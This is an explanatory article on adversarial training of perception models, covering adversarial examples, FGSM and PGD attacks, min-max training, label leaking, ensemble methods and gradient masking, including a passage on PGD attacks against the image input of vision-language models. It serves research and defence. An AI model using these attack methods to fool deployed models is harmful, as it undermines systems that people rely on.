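# Adversarial training of perception models: how it works, its variants, and what it protects against

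## Adversarial examples, attacks and the measures of robustness

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to make the network misclassify them, and the network learns the correct answers for the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to object detectors, models that combine images with text, and systems that read point clouds (the sets of 3D coordinates that a laser scanner produces). The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against manipulated inputs, but warns that it lowers accuracy.

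### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ. Its input x is a list of pixel values, and its output is one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training requires a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss and written L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

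The gradient of the loss with respect to θ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

An attacker can hold the parameters θ fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, computes it as easily as the gradient with respect to θ. The attacker can then increase the loss by changing the image slightly in the direction of ∇ₓL.

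Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Its companion, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

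### The discovery in deep networks

People were evading machine-learning systems well before deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field back to work on spam filters in the early 2000s, and complain that many surveys wrongly date its start to 2014. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that the best image classifiers of the day could also be fooled by altered inputs, which they named "adversarial examples". A group around Battista Biggio independently published a gradient-based attack on simpler models.

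Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r, measured by its length, that would make the network assign x + r to l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched for a value of c that gave a small change while still producing the label l. The method succeeded on every network and sample they tried. In one demonstration, they altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

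Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of the digits were still classified correctly.

Some of the examples also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training data into two halves and trained one network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with about 2% on unaltered digits. When they enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. So the weakness does not depend entirely on one training run, though most of the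 examples failed to transfer at their original size.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common definition, in which x′ is a valid adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. The set of all permitted perturbations is the perturbation set, and the limit ε on their size is the budget. The definition assumes that changes this small never alter what the picture shows.

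Two ways of measuring distance dominate:

- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm of δ is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at once, but each must stay between 0 and 255, so a red value of 3 can fall only to 0.

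An L2 budget instead limits the combined change across the whole image. With ε = 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over 3,072 values can move each by only about 2.3 brightness steps, but one who puts the whole change into a single value can move it by half the full range. Neither perturbation set contains the other, since changing every value by the full 8 steps allowed under L∞ gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget, while the single large change far exceeds the L∞ limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixed both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in the L∞ norm for ImageNet.

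Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks poorly match what real attackers do. They defend these attacks because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, and because a precise rule makes claims testable. But passing the test does not show that a model is safe in use. NIST describes a case that supports this. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients.

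### One step: FGSM

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, or 0 where the entry is exactly zero. In a single step, the attack then moves each pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

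The formula comes from an argument about why small changes do so much damage. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, adding δ shifts it by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget, the shift is largest when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, so that every term is positive. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the largest shift is ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, it is about 96m. If the signs are random, most terms cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.7m for weights of equal size. This is why random noise is a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

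Their measurements fit the argument. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A stronger model, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is large, a quarter of the brightness range, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can easily read the altered digits. A budget of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

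### Many steps: PGD

For a linear model FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only close to x, and a full-budget jump can land where the slope is quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is:

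xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

The pixel with a red value of 120 can serve as an example again, with the budget of 8 and step size of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. In this example, the random start has changed the value to 127. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and finds a small positive entry for this value, perhaps 0.0003, which means that more red would raise the loss. The sign function turns the entry into +1, so the step adds 2 and gives 129. That is 9 above the original and outside the budget, so the projection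 brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 numbers in the image go through the same operations simultaneously. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new image. Because the other numbers have changed too, the entry for this pixel may now be negative, in which case the red value drops to 126.

Under an L∞ budget, the projection clips each value separately. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

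PGD is an old attack, but it still works on much newer models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran it against the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about pictures. The attack lowered the accuracy of both. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 before the attack but lost less accuracy under it.

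### What the attacker wants and knows

The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer t, as in the ostrich example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the targeted version of FGSM as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)), which replaces the true label with t and subtracts the step to reduce the loss for t. Targeted attacks are harder because an untargeted attacker can use whichever wrong class is nearest. Which kind matters depends on the use. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify malware as harmless and has no interest in the opposite mistake.

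Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. They can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different queries and comparing the scores, or they can train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and rely on the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the substitute method had a success rate of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, after 800 queries to train the substitute.

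Carlini and colleagues say defenders should assume a white-box attacker, following an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that genuinely resists white-box attacks also resists black-box attacks, but the reverse is not true.

An attack can work even when the classifier sees the altered image only through a camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that many adversarial images still fooled an ImageNet classifier when shown to it through a phone camera, with no adjustment for the camera.

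### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the model misclassifies before the attack normally counts as wrong in both.

The words "under a stated attack and budget" carry a lot of weight. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had adversarially trained, in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

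| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD-7, made on a separately trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| PGD-7, made on a copy trained only on ordinary images | Black-box | 86.0% |

Under PGD-20, the network in the last row gets 4,580 of the 10,000 test images right, down from 8,730. Reading that row alone would give the false impression that the attack problem is nearly solved.

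Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images on which no permitted perturbation fools the model. Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is intractable in general. When an attack fails on an image, another permitted perturbation may still fool the model, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, which a stronger attack can lower but not raise. The bound can be far too high when a defence merely makes gradients misleading, which is called gradient masking. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.

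### Using the attacks as training data

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and about 1.3% with dropout (which randomly switches units off during training). The gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the network's inner layers. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they don't measure whether the network had become harder to attack. L-BFGS also needed too much computation per example to try the idea at scale. FGSM needed only one gradient computation per example, which made it possible to test properly whether a model can learn from the attacks made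 on it.

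## The training loop: generating attacks and learning from them

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training replaces each input's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget, and minimises the average of those.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

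where S is the perturbation set and E is the average over inputs x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack on one input, and the outer minimisation is the training. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, credit a 2015 paper by Huang and colleagues with first stating the problem for classifiers trained against an adversary.

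The formula is appealing because a low value amounts to a guarantee. If the largest cross-entropy within the budget is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability at every permitted point, including the unaltered image. It therefore classifies the image correctly, and no permitted attack can change its answer. But this holds only for the true maximum, and in practice training uses an estimate of it, and only on the training images.

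The formula also treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* and point to the limited robustness that such training has produced. One difficulty is that the image with the highest loss is not always one that the network gets wrong. Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered versions of an image. For the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and each of nine other classes about 0.08, so the answer is still right and the loss is 1.20. For the second, the correct class gets 0.48 and a single wrong class gets 0.52, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.73. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first image and misses the error.

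### One batch, step by step

Networks train on batches, which are small groups of examples, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, adversarial training does the following for each batch:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255 to each image.
3. Hold θ fixed and attack each image with seven PGD steps of size 2/255.
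4. Compute the network's loss on the attacked images, using the original correct labels.
5. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, and take one training step.
6. Throw the attacked images away and take the next batch.

Each batch needs eight gradient computations, while ordinary training needs one. Running PGD from several random starts per batch would require even more. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing so, because every image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

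The main remaining choice is which images to use in step 4. Some of the early methods below mix attacked and unaltered images, while Mądry and colleagues train on attacked images alone.

### A linear classifier worked through

For a linear classifier no search is necessary, because a formula gives the worst attack. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. By the argument behind FGSM, the worst perturbation under an L∞ budget of ε is δ = −ε·y·sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁, so

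worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

For example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), b = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.80. The L1 norm of w is 3.5, so the attack can reduce the margin by at most 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, to 0.45. The attacked input is x′ = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and its margin is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45, which matches the formula.

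We now train on x′ with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The attack has raised this loss from 0.371 to 0.493. One gradient descent step of size 1, with b held at 0, adds x′/(1 + e^0.45) ≈ 0.389·x′ to the weights, making them (2.117, −0.922, 0.539). The worst margin rises from 0.45 to about 0.505.

An ordinary training step on the unaltered x would also raise the worst margin, but only to 0.500. It improves the ordinary margin slightly more than the step on x′ does (0.865 against 0.862), but it increases the L1 norm by 0.155, twice as much, and a larger norm lets the attacker reduce the margin further. Most of the difference in norm comes from the second weight, which works against the correct answer because it is negative while its input is positive. The attack makes this input larger, so the step on x′ corrects the weight by 0.078 instead of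 0.031.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that keeps weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Adversarial training instead applies the penalty to the margin, inside the loss function. Once an example has a large margin, its loss is nearly flat and the penalty has little effect, whereas weight decay keeps pushing the weights down. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training on MNIST with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

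The linear case remains useful to theorists. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues exactly describe what adversarial training learns in a class of linear models, in the limit where the number of input dimensions and the number of training examples grow together.

### Why training can treat the attack as fixed

Step 5 computes the gradient with the attacked input x′ held constant, even though the worst attack depends on the weights. In the linear example, this still gives the correct gradient. Differentiating the worst margin with respect to w, including the attack's dependence on w, gives x − ε·sign(w), which is x′. Holding x′ constant gives the same result.

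Danskin's theorem (1967) extends this to other functions. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss over the perturbation set. Suppose that a single perturbation δ* attains this maximum, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in θ affects φ directly, by changing the loss at the current attack δ*, and indirectly, by shifting the best attack. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, no small permitted shift raises the loss to first order, so the indirect effect contributes nothing to the gradient.

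Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions in several ways. One is that most contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so the loss has kinks where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the kinks occupy zero volume, so training will almost never land on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) stresses that the theorem needs at least one optimal attack. At a suboptimal attack, the gradient can even be zero, which stops training while the worst-case loss is still high. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the training step at least makes progress against attacks in that region. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee progress against attacks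 in the rest of the perturbation set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and relies instead on the observation that the method works well in practice.

Even a perfect attack may not be enough. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any optimal attack lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. The trouble comes from ties. Suppose that a model has two parameters, u and v, and that two attacks A and B are equally bad at the current setting u = v = 0:

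- loss under A = 1 + 2u + v
- loss under B = 1 − u + v

If PGD finds A, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 against it moves the parameters to u = −0.2, v = −0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step would still increase it, but by less. Lowering v alone to −0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction. It computes several attacks for each input and looks for a weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in a version adapted to text. On CIFAR-10, training was more stable than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. However, Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU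 units with batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales activations using averages over the batch), and that current theory can't explain why. The usual justification for the loop is therefore incomplete, and the case for the method has to come from experiments.

### MNIST and ImageNet with one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues made the first large improvement in 2014. Their loss averaged the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed against the current network at every step. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was high, at 81.4%.

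Networks trained with random noise instead of adversarial examples still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, even though the noise had the same maximum size as the attack. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so a network can train on many noisy examples without any of them being hard.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training improved a network's accuracy on ordinary digits as well as its robustness. The network's layers were enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units, and training stopped when the error on attacked validation images ceased to fall. The error on unaltered test images averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training.

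In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, training an Inception v3 network on 50 machines. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave these a weight of 0.3 in the loss. Having clean and attacked images in the same batch turned out to matter for batch normalisation. They also drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

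Against that same attack at ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. When the researchers repeated the attack in many small steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the network without adversarial training. They also tried training on multi-step attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

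### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues used plain FGSM for both training and testing. The network was then more accurate on attacked images (88.7% at ε = 8) than on unaltered ones (76.6%), so the attack was clearly not making images harder to classify.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. The linear example shows this most clearly. Its worst perturbation is −ε·y·sign(w), so the signs are (−, +, −) when y is +1 and (+, −, +) when y is −1. A linear classifier can't exploit this pattern, but a deep network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it.

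The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. With the least-likely-class attack, clean accuracy was 77.3% and accuracy at ε = 8 was 73.4%. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing FGSM with the network's predicted label instead of the true one. They also found leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

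### PGD training, model size and random starts

Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that training on multi-step attacks can work. They trained a standard CIFAR-10 network and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways, and attacked all six with full access at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
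| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Because of label leaking, the FGSM-trained networks are more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but at this budget PGD fools them on every test image. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM adequate for small budgets, because the loss is then often close to linear across the whole perturbation set and one step ends near the point PGD would reach.

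Network size matters in adversarial training because the task is harder. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary (the surface where its prediction changes), while a robust one must put the whole box of permitted perturbations around the image on that side, which takes a more complicated boundary. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. In the CIFAR-10 results, the extra width raised clean accuracy under PGD training by 7.9 points but PGD-20 accuracy by only 2.1, so it mostly recovered clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost.

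Mądry and colleagues also used random starts to test whether PGD often got stuck at poor local maxima, which would make its estimate of the worst loss unreliable. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but at very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that one run is about as good as many, and conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that there could be rare points with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to. Their MNIST results also suggest some caution. With ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under 40-step PGD from one start, 90.4% under the worst of 20 starts, and 89.3% when those 20 starts ran for 100 steps.

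MNIST is in any case easy to defend. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer of their robust network were active, and those merely compared each pixel's brightness with a threshold. Since nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, a threshold removes most of a perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar robustness with no adversarial training, although no such trick exists for colour photographs.

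In 2021, Bai and colleagues called PGD training the standard method and listed an ImageNet network with 47.0% accuracy under PGD-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues had failed at ImageNet scale, though with a larger budget. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still use PGD training as one of their baselines in *Robust Alignment*.

### Why a stored batch goes stale

Adversarial retraining is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer attacks the finished network once, adds the resulting examples to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. Because the attack runs only once, it adds almost no computation per epoch, and the developer can use one that is slow or difficult to compute. The drawback is that the stored examples are worst cases for the original network, which changes as soon as retraining begins.

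The linear example shows how this goes wrong when we repeat the training step on a stored x′ = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The second weight starts at −1, rises with each step, and becomes positive at the seventeenth. From then on, the stored perturbation, which raised the second input from 0.1 to 0.2, makes the classifier's task easier. Training continues to increase the weight because the input looks useful. An attacker who recomputed the perturbation with a budget of 0.1 would now lower that input from 0.1 to 0, where it contributes nothing, so training on fresh attacks would stop increasing the weight at this point.

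Deep networks show the same gap between old and new attacks. The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost just over one point of accuracy to PGD-7 examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, but 37 points to the same attack on the network itself. These are results from testing, not from a retraining experiment, but they indicate that once a network has learned to resist examples made on the original network, it gains little from more training on them. A developer who retrained on such examples and then tested on similar stored ones could measure high accuracy even though a new attack would easily defeat the network.

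Intermediate schemes reuse old attacks but also update them. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of attacks and replaced part of it during training. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that save work by storing each image's perturbation from the previous epoch and using it as the starting point for a new gradient step.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The network in training influences how strong fresh attacks are, so it can lower its training loss by becoming hard to attack with one particular method, without becoming robust. This is an example of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it for one-step attacks on ImageNet. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the highest loss they could find with a multi-step attack, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained version.

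Tramèr and colleagues revealed the problem by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. At a budget of 16/256, this change to the attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network also caused more errors (36.3%) than one-step perturbations computed on the network itself. A smaller gap of this kind had appeared on MNIST in 2014, when the adversarially trained network made more errors on examples from the original network (19.6%) than on its own FGSM examples (17.9%).

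Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by taking some of the adversarial examples from other networks, which are already trained and don't change. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and replaces half of the images with one-step attacks on it. The attacks on fixed networks are stale in the sense described above, but the network in training cannot weaken them. They should also resemble the transferred examples that a black-box attacker would send.

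The table gives error rates for a larger network, Inception ResNet v2. The last column gives the highest error rate from any of a series of attacks that Tramèr and colleagues generated using networks they had kept out of training.

| Training | Clean error | One-step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
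| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The gain against transferred attacks is large, and clean accuracy falls only slightly. Adding a third fixed network to the two used for Inception v3 reduced the worst error under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, so most of the benefit comes from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and adding more of them helps little.

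In the first round of a 2017 competition, a network trained with this method came first of 70 entries, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. Other participants supplied the attacks without access to the defences. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, which let later entrants attack it directly. The winner of the final round used a different approach and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry had the highest worst-case accuracy, scoring at least 53.6% against every submitted attack. It randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

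The defence protects against attackers who must borrow their attacks from other networks, but it fails against those with full access, who can compute the network's own gradients and take a few more steps. Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, were about as successful as against ordinary one-step adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues rejected it as a white-box defence because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks. Bai and colleagues add that the fixed networks may be too alike, since networks trained in the ordinary way tend to share weaknesses. They describe later versions that force the networks to differ, for instance by pushing their gradients in different directions.

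## Telling real robustness from a failed attack

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A defender has to show that no perturbation works, since an attacker needs only one.

Even for well-established models, measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives scores for ImageNet models from RobustBench, all attacked on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under PGD-100. The ranking can also change. One convolutional network is more accurate than a small transformer under PGD-100 (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), although the second difference is only seven images.

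With gradient masking, the error can be nearly the whole score.

### How gradients come to mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker. The classifier may contain a step with no useful derivative. It may behave randomly, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous.

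Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves this code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 turns the next zero into a one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though small changes to the image can still alter the network's input.

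Masking can also come from rounding. Suppose a network scores the correct class 2 points above its only rival. The correct class then gets a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the remaining 0.12. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the network makes the same decisions, but the remainder falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit numbers. The gradient's sign is then also zero, so an attack that steps along the sign never changes the input.

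Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a published CIFAR-10 network was less robust than one attack suggested. An improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, but the same search with a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's output scores reduced it to 41.16%.

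### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect the attack:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

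None of these should happen if the stronger attack is working properly. A white-box attacker, for instance, can always ignore the gradients and use the black-box method. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network, which is the second sign. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case.

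Researchers have also examined how the loss rises during an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded it during PGD-20 on two small adversarially trained networks that classify pictures of clothing. At a budget of 0.1, the networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) and similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%). At a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was 8.35% for one network and 68.24% for the other, so similar loss curves at one budget don't imply similar robustness at another.

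### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the papers had set.

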